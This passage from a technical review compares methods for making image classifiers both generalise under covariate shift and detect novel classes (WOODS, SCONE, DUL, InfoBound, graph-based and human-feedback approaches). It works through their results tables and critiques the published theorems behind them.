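With no noisy images in the pool, WOODS did better on both accuracy and detection than the ordinary network, which had a shifted accuracy of 75.05% and, with the energy score, an FPR95 of 35.59%. The accuracy gain is small and may be chance, but detection clearly improved without a loss of accuracy. When noisy images are added to the pool, accuracy falls while detection hardly changes. The share of noisy images determines only how many of them the training pushes towards high energy, not how noisy they are, although Bai and colleagues suggest that a larger share means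 a more severe covariate shift.

Methods that treat the whole pool as outliers are even worse at classifying noisy images. When half the pool was noisy, outlier exposure classified only 37.61% of noisy images correctly and energy training only 20.74%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Both had an FPR95 below 1%, and outlier exposure still had an ID accuracy of 94.68%.

Zhang and colleagues found losses even with outlier sets that contained no noisy images, so noisy images in the pool are not the only source of the conflict. House numbers are a much narrower group than those outliers, and the network can probably learn to reject house numbers without using features that noisy photographs also have.

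### SCONE's margin

SCONE, the method Bai and colleagues propose, keeps the WOODS objective but tightens one constraint. At least 95% of labelled images must have energy below a negative number η, called the margin, rather than below zero. Setting η to 0 gives WOODS.

A low energy requires at least one high logit. With ten classes, an energy of −10 means that the largest logit is at least 7.7, and the classification constraint should make this the logit of the correct class. Raising the correct logit for a clean image of a truck also raises it for a noisy image with similar features. The objective still rewards high energy on the noisy image, but the network has to satisfy the constraint first, so the noisy image's energy tends to fall too.

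The measured energies fit this account. With the margin, the typical energy of clean images fell from about −5 to about −16, and the typical energy of noisy images moved closer to that of clean images.

### Proposition 3.1

Bai and colleagues support the margin with a proof for a simplified case. They assume two classes and a fixed way of computing features. They also assume that every shifted image x_c has a known image x of the same class within distance δ in feature space, and that the network classifies every known image correctly and gives it energy below η.

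Let g(x) be the first logit minus the second, so that a positive value means class 1. The proof sets the two logits to g/2 and −g/2, and assumes that g is L-Lipschitz, which means it changes by at most L times the distance moved in feature space. The proposition then states that if

η < −log 2 − ½Lδ

the network classifies every shifted image correctly and the detector accepts it.

The proof of correct classification takes three steps:

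1. The energy is E(x) = −log(exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2)). The sum inside the logarithm is at most 2 exp(|g|/2), so an energy below η requires |g(x)| > −2η − 2 log 2.
2. If x belongs to class 1, g(x) is positive. Moving to x_c lowers it by at most Lδ, so g(x_c) > −2η − 2 log 2 − Lδ.
3. The condition on η makes the right-hand side positive, so x_c also gets label 1. The argument for class 2 is the same with the signs reversed.

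For example, if Lδ is 4, η must be below −2.69. With η = −3, g(x) is above 4.61 for a known image of class 1, and g(x_c) is above 0.61 for its shifted neighbour.

The claim about detection is empty because the detector in this set-up can't reject any image, including novel ones. It is designed to reject images with energy above zero, but exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) is at least 2 for any g, so the energy never exceeds −log 2, or about −0.69. No amount of training could push a wild image over the threshold, so the simplified case can't represent the failure that SCONE is meant to fix.

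The claim about classification is valid, but it assumes that L stays the same as η falls. A network can also reach lower energies by doubling all its logits, which doubles L and changes no labels. Real networks can also meet the constraint by adding 10 to every logit, which lowers every energy by exactly 10 and leaves the labels unchanged. The proof rules out adding a constant by making the two logits opposites. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a margin improves accuracy in practice.

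### Varying the margin

With half the pool noisy and house numbers as the novel class, the margin had a large effect. All figures except η are percentages.

| Margin η | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 | Wild images rejected at zero energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
| −1 | 55.55 | 2.56 | 57.53 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 19.04 | 16.23 |
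| −50 | 84.56 | 19.24 | 16.20 |

ID accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.0% throughout. Small margins had little effect, probably because most clean images had energies well below −2 even without a margin. As the margin went from −2 to −10, OOD accuracy rose by 26 points and FPR95 more than tripled. Beyond −10, detection got much worse with no gain in OOD accuracy, so −20 is a bad choice.

Bai and colleagues tested no margins between −2 and −10, where almost all of the change happens. A margin of −5, for example, might have kept most of the accuracy while weakening detection less.

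The SCONE paper describes the loss of detection as slight, but FPR95 is five times as high with a margin of −10 as without one. It is still far better than the ordinary network's 35.59% with the same score. However, when *InfoBound* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted rejected noisy images as errors, SCONE's accuracy fell from 84.69% to 58.99%.

A developer with only unlabelled deployment data cannot compute the accuracy or FPR95 columns. Bai and colleagues therefore choose the margin from the last column, which needs no labels. They look for the point where the share of rejected images drops sharply, which suggests that the detector has stopped rejecting most noisy images. In this experiment the drop occurs at −10.

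### How much the margin contributes

SCONE's 84.69% is almost 10 points above the ordinary network's accuracy, but the experiments with different mixtures suggest that the gain came from the noisy images in the pool and that the margin alone did almost nothing for accuracy. With no noisy images, SCONE reached 76.52%, against 76.44% for WOODS. As the share of noisy images rose to 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, SCONE's accuracy rose to 78.27%, 80.70%, 84.69% and 86.18%. This conclusion assumes that the margin was −10 throughout. Bai and colleagues list that value for these runs, but they also describe choosing the margin separately for each mixture.

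This is surprising because the images have no labels and the objective raises their energy. One possible explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the training batches. If clean and noisy images pass through the network together, those statistics reflect both, which can improve accuracy on the noisy images without labels.

A result from Zhu and colleagues makes this more plausible. They trained a network in the same setting without their two added losses. Over three collections of novel classes, it averaged 83.44% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR95 of 21.89%, compared with 84.94% and 19.41% for SCONE. They don't say whether this network still processed the wild images. If it did, most of SCONE's advantage over ordinary training comes from exposure to noise, and the margin mainly keeps the WOODS objective from undoing that advantage.

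### Other novel classes and other shifts

The size of the conflict depends heavily on which novel classes the pool contains. In the next table, half the pool is again noisy. All figures are percentages, and the ordinary network's shifted accuracy is 75.05% in every row.

| Novel classes | Ordinary network, energy: FPR95 | WOODS: shifted accuracy | WOODS: FPR95 | SCONE: shifted accuracy | SCONE: FPR95 |
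|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 35.59 | 52.76 | 2.11 | 84.69 | 10.86 |
| Places365 | 40.14 | 54.58 | 30.48 | 85.21 | 37.56 |
| LSUN-C | 8.26 | 76.90 | 1.80 | 84.58 | 10.23 |
| LSUN-R | 27.58 | 78.75 | 0.60 | 80.31 | 0.87 |
| Textures | 52.79 | 83.14 | 39.10 | 85.56 | 37.15 |

WOODS lost accuracy relative to the ordinary network on only two of the five collections. On Textures it gained 8 points without the margin, which also fits the idea that exposure to noise helps. Adding the margin on Textures improved both accuracy and detection. It also improved both in a small experiment on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the novel class, raising accuracy on corrupted digits from 88.10% to 96.51% and lowering FPR95 from 0.194% to 0.017%.

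SCONE was more accurate than the ordinary network on noisy images with every collection, and its FPR95 was lower on all but LSUN-C. On Places365, however, its FPR95 was less than 3 points lower.

The margin's effect also depends on the type of corruption. With house numbers as the novel class, the margin raised accuracy under glass blur from 38.22% to 69.32%, while FPR95 rose from 1.63% to 12.80%. Under defocus blur, WOODS already classified 94.76% of images correctly, almost as many as without blur. There, the label-free rule chose a margin that added only 0.10 points of accuracy but raised FPR95 from 0.88% to 11.19%.

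The same trade-off appears with larger photographs. Bai and colleagues used ImageNet-100 as the known data, Gaussian noise as the shift and plants from iNaturalist as the novel classes. SCONE classified 65.34% of the shifted images correctly, compared with 44.46% for WOODS, but its FPR95 was 27.13%, compared with 10.50% for WOODS.

They give no result for an ordinary network in that experiment, but Zhu and colleagues give one in their version of it. The noise there seems to have been much milder, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

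| Training, in Zhu and colleagues' version | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, energy score | 89.34 | 84.96 | 43.07 |
| WOODS | 81.76 | 25.80 | 1.83 |
| SCONE | 88.42 | 81.90 | 9.93 |

SCONE recovers most of the accuracy that WOODS loses, but it remains 3 points below the ordinary network. This evidence suggests that SCONE is a compromise between the two methods rather than an improvement in both generalisation and detection. Many developers would accept that compromise because FPR95 falls by 33 points.

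There is less evidence on shifts other than corruption. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, SCONE averaged 86.4% accuracy on an unfamiliar style, against 85.7% for ordinary training. It was 6 points better on cartoons but almost 2 points worse on both sketches and photographs. The experiment did not compare SCONE's detection with that of other methods.

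### Equal distance, equal treatment

Zhu and colleagues give a geometric reason why a margin can weaken detection. Suppose a noisy truck and a house number both lie within distance ε of some clean image in feature space. If the energy changes by at most L times the distance moved, and every clean image has energy below η, then for both images

E < η + Lε

Choosing η ≤ −Lε guarantees that the detector accepts every shifted image within that distance, and every novel one too, because the bound does not depend on the image's class. With Lε = 8 and a margin of −10, both the truck and the house number have energies below −2.

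Their formal proof uses a two-class energy that, like the one in Bai and colleagues' proof, can never rise above zero, so its detector would accept every input anyway. But the same argument gives the bound for any number of classes if no logit changes faster than L, because the energy never changes by more than the largest change in any single logit.

The argument matters in practice only if novel images lie as close to known ones as shifted images do. Zhu and colleagues used the pretrained network's representations to measure the distance from each shifted and each novel image to its nearest known image. The two sets of distances overlapped substantially.

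The result under defocus blur fits this explanation, because the margin worsened detection even though the blurred images did not need it. But the argument does not show that the trade-off is inevitable. L is the fastest rate at which energy can change in any direction, so energy could rise more slowly towards noisy trucks than towards house numbers. A margin smaller than the guarantee requires might then separate the two. Training can also move the features.

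One result that does not fit is SCONE's FPR95 on house numbers, which was 1.60% with no noisy images in the pool, against 1.18% for WOODS. With 10% noisy images, it was 10.61%. If the margin was −10 in both cases, the margin alone did almost no harm, and detection got much worse only when the pool also contained noisy images. With noisy images in the pool, the objective rewards high energy on both the noisy images and the house numbers, while the margin holds down the energy of anything that resembles a clean image. As a result, the network may separate neither group well.

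SCONE's results also depend on the share of novel images in the pool. Zhu and colleagues kept noisy images at 50% and raised the share of novel images, which were house numbers, from 15% to 50%. SCONE's FPR95 fell from 12.52% to 6.63%, and its accuracy on shifted images fell from 82.26% to 81.08%. In deployment, novel classes are more likely to be rare, which makes detection harder.

### Training and testing on the same novel classes

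In all the CIFAR-10 results above, the novel images in the pool come from the same collection as the novel test images, so a detector tested on house numbers, for example, has already trained on other house numbers.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues show how much this can make detection look better than it is. They trained WOODS on CIFAR-100 with pools in which 10% of the images were novel, taken first from the test collection and then from a general set of web images. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

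| Novel test images | No wild data, energy score | Pool with web images | Pool with matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.82 | 71.67 | 0.52 |
| LSUN-C | 35.32 | 15.03 | 0.93 |
| LSUN-R | 79.47 | 59.27 | 0.38 |
| Textures | 79.41 | 61.38 | 17.92 |
| Places365 | 80.56 | 64.19 | 37.90 |

With matching images, the detector accepted about one house number in 200. With web images, it accepted more than two in three. Training with web images still helped on every collection, but the average FPR95 was 54.3%, against 11.5% with matching images. (The networks also trained for half as long with web images, which may account for some of the difference.)

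Matching is a reasonable assumption for some uses. A driving system that has encountered deer this month will probably encounter more next month, and the point of using deployment data is to learn from the first ones. The matched results therefore show how well a detector handles novel classes that it has already seen many times without labels, but they give little evidence of how well it handles a new class the first time it appears.

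This evidence also lacks real pools of deployment data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors for plant diseases, calls the assumptions behind WOODS the most realistic of any method it tests. But its wild data are also an artificial mixture of unlabelled plant photographs and images of unrelated objects from ImageNet-O.

Conditions in deployment can also change after training. Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Temp-SCONE* that SCONE's performance drops significantly when it moves to a new domain. Their extension penalises sudden changes in the network's confidence from one period to the next. However, computing the penalty requires knowing which wild images are covariate-shifted, and unlabelled deployment data do not provide that information.

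*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) identifies the lack of labels as the fundamental difficulty with wild data. Its method selects a small number of informative images from the pool for people to label. A person can easily tell a noisy truck from a house number, even when the two are equally far from the nearest clean image in the network's feature space.

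## Methods meant to remove the conflict

SCONE recovers accuracy on shifted images by giving up some detection performance, and later methods are meant to avoid this trade-off. Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL) still trains on auxiliary outliers but changes what the network is trained to do with them. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 5.89%, against 41.96% for an ordinary network, with no loss of accuracy on shifted images. Other methods use unlabelled deployment data differently, or ask people to label part of it. The measured improvements are often large, but the theorems offered to explain them are much weaker than they look.

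### Uncertainty that leaves the prediction unchanged

Zhang and colleagues designed DUL to avoid the conflict described in their theorem, in which near-uniform predictions on novel inputs are associated with high loss on shifted ones. DUL instead raises a different kind of uncertainty on novel inputs, which can grow while the prediction stays confident.

It treats the network's outputs as the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The parameters are positive, and the final prediction is the average of the distribution:

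p(k|x) = αₖ / α₀, where α₀ = Σₖ αₖ

The ratios between the parameters determine the prediction, and their sum, α₀, determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around that prediction. With three classes, the parameters (100, 10, 10) and (10, 1, 1) both give probabilities of 83%, 8% and 8%, but the second distribution is about three times as wide.

The entropy of the final prediction measures overall uncertainty. Part of this is data uncertainty, the average entropy of the sets of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The rest is distributional uncertainty, which should be high when an input does not match the training data.

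| Parameters | Prediction | Standard deviation of the first probability | Overall uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 10, 10) | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.566 | 0.558 | 0.008 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.103 | 0.566 | 0.496 | 0.070 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.236 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

A prior network trains outliers towards (1, 1, 1), which raises distributional uncertainty but also makes the prediction uniform. DUL instead encourages a change like the one from (100, 10, 10) to (10, 1, 1). It fine-tunes a finished classifier with the loss

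cross-entropy on labelled images + λ × average of max(0, h₀ + m − h) over outliers + γ × average of KL(p‖p₀) over outliers

Here h₀ and h are an outlier's distributional uncertainty before and after the change, and m is the required increase. Zhang and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is −4.59, −2.98 and −0.69 for the three rows of the table. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new prediction p and the original prediction p₀, which is zero when the two are identical.

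DUL is closely related to the energy score. Exponentiating the logits is one way to get positive Dirichlet parameters. The prediction is then the ordinary softmax, and the sum of the parameters, α₀, equals exp(−E). Changing the parameters from (100, 10, 10) to (10, 1, 1) subtracts 2.30 from every logit, which raises the energy from −4.79 to −2.48 without changing any class probability. Ordinary energy training could also raise energy this way, but it lowers the largest logit most, which tends to flatten the prediction.

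If the effect spreads to a noisy photograph of a truck, all its logits fall together, so the classifier still predicts "truck". The detector may nevertheless become more likely to reject the photograph, which shifted accuracy would not measure.

Zhang and colleagues measured the three kinds of uncertainty on images of textures. Without the KL penalty, all three rose. With it, distributional uncertainty rose, data uncertainty fell and overall uncertainty stayed the same, as the method requires. But data uncertainty is supposed to describe how ambiguous an image is, and fine-tuning a network does not make a texture less ambiguous, so the fall in data uncertainty on outliers is a by-product of holding overall uncertainty fixed.

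### DUL's results

The table compares DUL with an ordinary network that uses the MSP score. The shift is Gaussian noise, and all figures are percentages.

| Known classes | Training | Outliers | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | None | 96.11 | 87.35 | 41.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | ImageNet-RC | 96.02 | 88.01 | 5.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | TIN-597 | 96.06 | 87.93 | 6.87 |
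| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | None | 80.99 | 55.95 | 74.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | ImageNet-RC | 81.30 | 56.27 | 12.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | TIN-597 | 80.85 | 56.19 | 23.32 |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | None | 85.15 | 74.84 | 58.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | DUL | The other 800 ImageNet classes | 85.65 | 75.59 | 49.14 |

DUL did not lower shifted accuracy in any of these experiments. The small gains on CIFAR-100 are weak evidence of an improvement, because accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between runs. On ImageNet-200, much of the improvement in detection depends on which baseline DUL is compared with. Using the largest logit as the score on the ordinary network gives an FPR95 of 51.62% without any outlier training, only 2.5 points worse than DUL.

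The CIFAR-10 comparison also depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 9.55% on shifted data with the weight of the outlier penalty set to zero. If that is the fairer baseline, DUL's error of 11.99% is about 2.4 points worse. This is only a possibility, because that experiment disagrees with the main results in other ways too.

Adding DUL's KL penalty to older methods shows the penalty's effect more clearly. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC as the outliers.

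| Training | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy margins | 96.10 | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| Energy margins with the penalty | 95.19 | 87.45 | 6.17 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04 | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| Outlier exposure with the penalty | 96.10 | 87.41 | 29.56 |

With outlier exposure, the penalty restored accuracy but ruined detection. Zhang and colleagues' figures show an accuracy gain of almost 15 points, although they write that this combination cannot improve accuracy substantially. Detection failed because outlier exposure trains the model to make uniform predictions on outliers, while the penalty trains it to keep its original ones. MSP depends only on the predicted probabilities, so perfect enforcement of the penalty would leave every outlier's score unchanged. Energy can change while those probabilities stay the same, which is why the penalty combined with the energy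 method still detects outliers well.

### Sketches, paintings and a panda

Wang and Li work on the features rather than the outputs, using the same unlabelled pool as SCONE. They treat every altered version of every image, such as a crop or a blurred copy, as a point in a graph. Two points have a strong edge if they are likely to come from the same original image or from two labelled images of the same class.

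Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix of each point's total weight. The method looks for a matrix F, with a few features for each point, that minimises

‖D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) − FFᵀ‖²

The best F comes from the leading eigenvectors of the normalised matrix, so finding it amounts to a spectral decomposition. The matrix for a real dataset would be enormous, so Wang and Li train a neural network with a contrastive loss that has the same solution. The loss pulls the features of strongly connected images together and pushes other pairs apart.

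They analyse an example with five kinds of image. Sketches of angels and tigers are the labelled data, paintings of angels and tigers are covariate-shifted, and a panda is the novel class. The edges depend on the probability that altering one kind of image produces another:

- ρ for the same class and the same style
- α for the same class in a different style
- β for a different class in the same style
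- γ for a different class in a different style

The analysis assumes that ρ is much larger than α and β, which are much larger than γ. It fixes the weights of the unlabelled and labelled edges at 5 and 1, and the network keeps three features per image. Under these assumptions, a linear classifier trained on the sketches labels both paintings correctly if 9/8 α > β and fails if 9/8 α < β (Theorem 4.1).

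A rough calculation, which sets ρ to 1 and γ to 0 and ignores products of the small numbers α and β, shows where the condition comes from. Two eigenvalues are 1, one for a feature that all angels and tigers share and one for a feature that only the panda has. The contrast between angels and tigers has eigenvalue 1 − 4β, and the contrast between sketches and paintings has eigenvalue 1 − 4.5α. The one remaining feature captures whichever contrast has the larger eigenvalue, so it captures the class contrast when 4β < 4.5α. Without the labelled edges the condition would be α > β, so the labels make it slightly easier to meet.

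The failing case differs from most real classifiers. As Wang and Li point out, the two paintings receive identical features. The two sketches do too, so the network cannot tell an angel from a tiger even in its labelled data, whereas real networks usually fail on shifted images while remaining accurate on clean ones. The failure also depends on limiting the network to three features, since a fourth would let it keep both contrasts.

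The two tasks conflict little in this example. The squared distance between the panda and the sketches stays between about 9 and 10 over the values Wang and Li plot, whether or not generalisation succeeds. One reason is that the panda differs from every other image in both class and style, so all its edges are the weakest kind. A sketch of a panda would be harder to separate from the labelled sketches.

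In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and Li trained a network from scratch for 1,000 epochs with the contrastive loss, fine-tuned it on the labelled images, and used nearest-neighbour distance as the OOD score. All results are percentages.

| Novel classes | Method | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SCONE | 94.65 | 84.69 | 10.86 |
| SVHN | Graph method | 93.10 | 86.62 | 0.13 |
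| LSUN-C | SCONE | 93.73 | 84.58 | 10.23 |
| LSUN-C | Graph method | 92.61 | 85.88 | 1.76 |
| Textures | SCONE | 93.97 | 85.56 | 37.15 |
| Textures | Graph method | 92.50 | 81.40 | 12.05 |

The method detects OOD data much better than SCONE on all three collections in the table, but its ID accuracy is more than 1 point lower on each, and its shifted accuracy on Textures is also 4 points lower. Averaged over five collections, its FPR95 is 8.34 points lower than SCONE's. The reductions on the three collections in the table add up to more than the total reduction over all five, so its FPR95 on the other two, Places365 and LSUN-R, must have been slightly higher than SCONE's on average.

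Some of the gain may also come from the detection score. On an ordinary network, nearest-neighbour distance has an FPR95 of 39.50% on Textures, against 52.79% for energy, which SCONE uses. But the score cannot explain why the graph method did better than an earlier spectral method built for discovering new classes. The two methods were almost equal on house numbers, but on Textures the earlier one had an accuracy of 62.86% on shifted data and an FPR95 of 39.04%.

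### InfoBound's two losses

SCONE's objective raises the energy of the whole unlabelled pool, including noisy images of known classes. InfoBound, the method of Zhu and colleagues, first provisionally labels each image in the pool "novel" if its energy is above a threshold and "known" otherwise. Training then adds two losses to the usual cross-entropy.

One loss acts on the features. Writing z for an image's feature vector, it is

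2 × average of z_labelled · z_novel − average of z_labelled · z_known

Lowering it makes the features of labelled images less like those of supposedly novel images and more like those of supposedly known ones. The other loss separates the energies:

average of 1 / (1 + exp(βE)) over novel images + average of 1 / (1 + exp(−βE)) over labelled and known images

The loss is small when novel images have energy well above zero and the others have energy well below zero. It therefore pushes a noisy truck image with the right provisional label towards low energy, whereas SCONE's objective pushes it towards high energy. If the sorting step mistakes the truck image for a novel one, both losses push it in the wrong direction.

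Zhu and colleagues argue that SCONE treats noisy and novel images the same when they are equally far from clean ones. This argument need not apply to InfoBound, because its feature loss can change those distances.

The name InfoBound refers to an upper bound on mutual information, a measure of how much two variables reveal about each other. Zhu and colleagues turn two feature vectors into probabilities with a softmax, form a matrix P from their products, and prove that

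mutual information ≤ z_known · z_novel + sum of the off-diagonal entries of P

They then minimise the dot product to lower the bound. But the dot product is the sum of the diagonal entries of P, and all the entries of P sum to 1, so the right-hand side is always 1. Reducing the dot product raises the other term by the same amount, so the bound is no reason to expect the loss to help. The loss may still work as a contrastive loss, and the experiments are the evidence for that.

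### A theorem that promises zero error

Theorem 1 in the InfoBound paper compares the method with plain training on labelled images. For every δ > 0 it states

P(InfoBound's loss on shifted images / lowest loss that plain training ever reaches ≥ δ) = 0

Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the formula implies that the ratio must be zero, so InfoBound's loss must also be zero whenever plain training's loss is finite. This is a much stronger result than Zhu and colleagues' interpretation, which is that InfoBound always has the lower error.

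Their own results rule this out. With house numbers as the novel class, the network trained with InfoBound mislabelled 15.62% of noisy CIFAR-10 images, compared with 24.95% for the network trained without it, a ratio of 0.63. On ImageNet-100 the error rates were 15.00% and 15.04%, a ratio of almost 1. The theorem uses squared loss rather than error rate, but a network that mislabels 15% of images cannot have a squared loss of zero. These networks therefore do not meet the idealised conditions that the proof requires.

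The guarantees about detection also depend on strong assumptions. Theorem 2 assumes that training has made both losses small and that the provisional labels are correct. Theorem 3 concludes that InfoBound has a lower FPR95 than SCONE, but it assumes most of what needs to be shown, namely that some energy threshold accepts every shifted image and rejects some of the novel ones.

### What InfoBound achieved

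The CIFAR-10 experiments use the same pool as SCONE. All figures are percentages.

| Novel classes | SCONE: shifted accuracy | SCONE: FPR95 | InfoBound: shifted accuracy | InfoBound: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.69 | 10.86 | 84.38 | 2.92 |
| LSUN-C | 84.58 | 10.23 | 84.63 | 3.72 |
| Textures | 85.56 | 37.15 | 85.07 | 35.22 |

InfoBound's accuracy is within half a point of SCONE's, and it detects novel images better, though only slightly on Textures. Zhu and colleagues removed the added losses to see what each contributed. These figures are averages over the three collections.

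| Added losses | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.44 | 21.89 |
| Energy loss only | 83.54 | 24.00 |
| Feature loss only | 84.68 | 14.97 |
| Both | 84.69 | 13.95 |

The feature loss does nearly all the work. The energy loss makes detection worse on its own and only slightly better in combination.

InfoBound still shows a weaker form of the conflict when the make-up of the pool changes. With house numbers at 10% of the pool and no noisy images, its accuracy on shifted data was 76.54% and its FPR95 was 0.48%. When noisy images made up 90% of the pool, accuracy rose to 87.18%, but FPR95 also worsened, to 4.34%. The same change raised SCONE's FPR95 to 13.68%, so InfoBound was less affected.

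InfoBound's best evidence comes from ImageNet-100. FPR95 fell from 43.07% for an ordinary network with the energy score to 5.18% for InfoBound, while accuracy on shifted data stayed at about 85%. SCONE lost 3 points of accuracy in the same experiment.

Zhu and colleagues also tested InfoBound on driving scenes, where the system must locate objects as well as name them. The labelled images show clear or overcast weather, and the shifted ones show rain, fog, snow or partial cloud. Novel objects come from two general photograph collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how accurately the system locates and labels objects, and higher is better. The table gives results with MS-COCO.

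| Method | mAP, familiar weather | mAP, other weather | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 33.3 | 30.8 | 70.3 |
| SIREN | 33.0 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| SAFE | 31.8 | 33.1 | 51.1 |
| InfoBound | 32.0 | 33.9 | 24.8 |

Testing on shifted weather is a welcome change from Gaussian noise, and InfoBound scores highest on both the weather shift and detection. However, its training also included 20 unlabelled images of the shifted weather and 20 images containing novel objects. VOS, SIREN and SAFE are designed for detection alone, so the comparison does not show how they would perform with the same extra images. InfoBound's lower score in familiar weather is a minor drawback.

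### Paying for labels

Sorting the pool automatically is error-prone, but a person can do it easily. In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) study which images a person should label. If an image's OOD score is extreme, the detector probably classifies it correctly already. The most useful images to label have scores at which noisy and novel images are equally common, because a detector based on the score can do no better than guess there.

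AHA finds that score with a noisy binary search. A person labels images near a candidate score, and the search moves up or down depending on whether novel or noisy images seem more common there. A single label can mislead because both kinds occur on either side of the score. The search therefore keeps a range of plausible scores instead of halving the interval each time. AHA uses the remaining labels on images just above and just below the chosen score.

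*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* selects images from an unlabelled pool for people to label. For each image, it calculates how the network's weights would change if the predicted label were treated as correct, subtracts the average change for labelled images, and measures how far the result extends in the direction along which these results vary most across the pool. People then label the images with the largest values as either a known class or "novel".

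*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* also gives the detector an output of its own. The classifier learns from the original labelled images and the newly labelled noisy ones, while the detector learns to separate the original images from those labelled novel. The network no longer needs flat or weak class logits to reject an image. But detectors with extra outputs often share features with the classifier, and these features can still cause conflict. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding an output usually means training from scratch, whereas DUL can fine-tune an existing network.

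Both methods do far better than SCONE on CIFAR-10. AHA used a few hundred labels and the other method 1,000. All figures are percentages.

| Method | SVHN: shifted accuracy | SVHN: FPR95 | Textures: shifted accuracy | Textures: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE | 84.69 | 10.86 | 85.56 | 37.15 |
| Human feedback, separate detector | 88.26 | 0.12 | 90.31 | 4.91 |
| AHA | 89.01 | 0.08 | 90.51 | 5.63 |

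Over five collections, AHA averaged 90.00% accuracy on shifted data and an FPR95 of 3.54%, while SCONE averaged 84.95% and 19.33%. The two methods had about the same ID accuracy.

More labels improved both generalisation and detection. With textures as the novel class, *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* reports that increasing the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 raised shifted accuracy from 86.62% to 91.09% and lowered FPR95 from 22.16% to 3.60%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having labels, rather than from how the images are chosen. With 1,000 labels, choosing images at random gave 89.22% accuracy and 9.45% FPR95, compared with 90.31% and 4.91% for the gradient method.

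The choice of which images to label matters more when labels are scarce. With 100 labels, choosing the images with the largest gradient scores yielded 43 novel ones. Choosing images near the boundary of the known data yielded only 6, and FPR95 was 41.72%, almost twice as high as with gradient scores.

These results suggest that much of the conflict in SCONE's setting comes from not knowing which images are noisy and which are novel. They do not show how much the separate detector contributes, because the comparison with SCONE changes both the labels and the detector.

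### Data that change over time

Naiknaware and colleagues test whether a joint method can keep working as conditions drift. Their extension of SCONE penalises falls in confidence on ordinary images and rises in confidence on noisy ones. The second penalty is surprising, since a network that generalises better would normally become more confident on noisy images.

One experiment uses portraits from American school yearbooks taken over about a century, with other face photographs as the novel data. Another uses CLEAR, a collection of photographs divided into ten periods. In both, the extension generally improved accuracy on noisy images. With a vision transformer on CLEAR, detection also improved in the later periods, but with a convolutional network the results were mixed.

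When the known data changed abruptly from one image collection to another, the extension did no better than SCONE. After the first change, both methods had a sharply higher FPR95 and lower accuracy.

Some recent work on "joint" reliability pairs out-of-distribution detection with an ability other than generalisation. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes SURE+, a training method for recognising both novel inputs and known inputs that the classifier mislabels. It combines two kinds of image blending, RegMixup and RegPixMix. Flagging a mislabelled truck is useful, but it does not mean the classifier can label the truck correctly in snow, so success at this task would not resolve the trade-off.

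### What each method must be given

DUL needs auxiliary outliers but no examples of the shift, so its 88.01% is its accuracy under a kind of noise absent from its training. Zhang and colleagues also require the outliers' classes to differ from those in the detection tests, and they describe the dependence on outliers as a limitation.

The graph method and InfoBound need unlabelled shifted images and unlabelled images of the novel classes. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that the unlabelled shifted images come from the same distribution as the shifted test images. AHA and the other human-feedback method also need unlabelled images of both kinds, and then need labels for some of them.

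As with SCONE, much of InfoBound's accuracy comes from access to the shift itself. It reached 84.59% when half the pool was noisy but only 76.54% with no noisy images, close to the ordinary network's 75.05%. A developer who expects snow and has already collected images of it can expect the larger kind of gain. The result without noisy images is a better guide to accuracy under a corruption that nobody anticipated.

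The two studies also start from different baselines. DUL's 88.01% is less than 1 point above its ordinary network, while InfoBound's 84.38% is more than 9 points above its baseline, so DUL's higher figure does not mean that it generalises better.

### Better on both measures

If a new method beats an earlier one on both accuracy and detection, the earlier method gave up more accuracy than its level of detection required. The comparison doesn't show whether the new method could improve further on one without getting worse at the other.

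The CIFAR-10 results with ImageNet-RC show the difference.

| Training | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 72.57 | 6.63 |
| Energy margins | 79.03 | 3.61 |
| Prior network | 85.52 | 4.28 |
| DUL | 88.01 | 5.89 |

DUL beats outlier exposure on both measures, so there is no reason to accept outlier exposure's loss of 15 points. But among the other three, each gain in accuracy still comes with a higher FPR95. Adding DUL's penalty to energy training also raises both, accuracy by 8 points and FPR95 from 3.61% to 6.17%.

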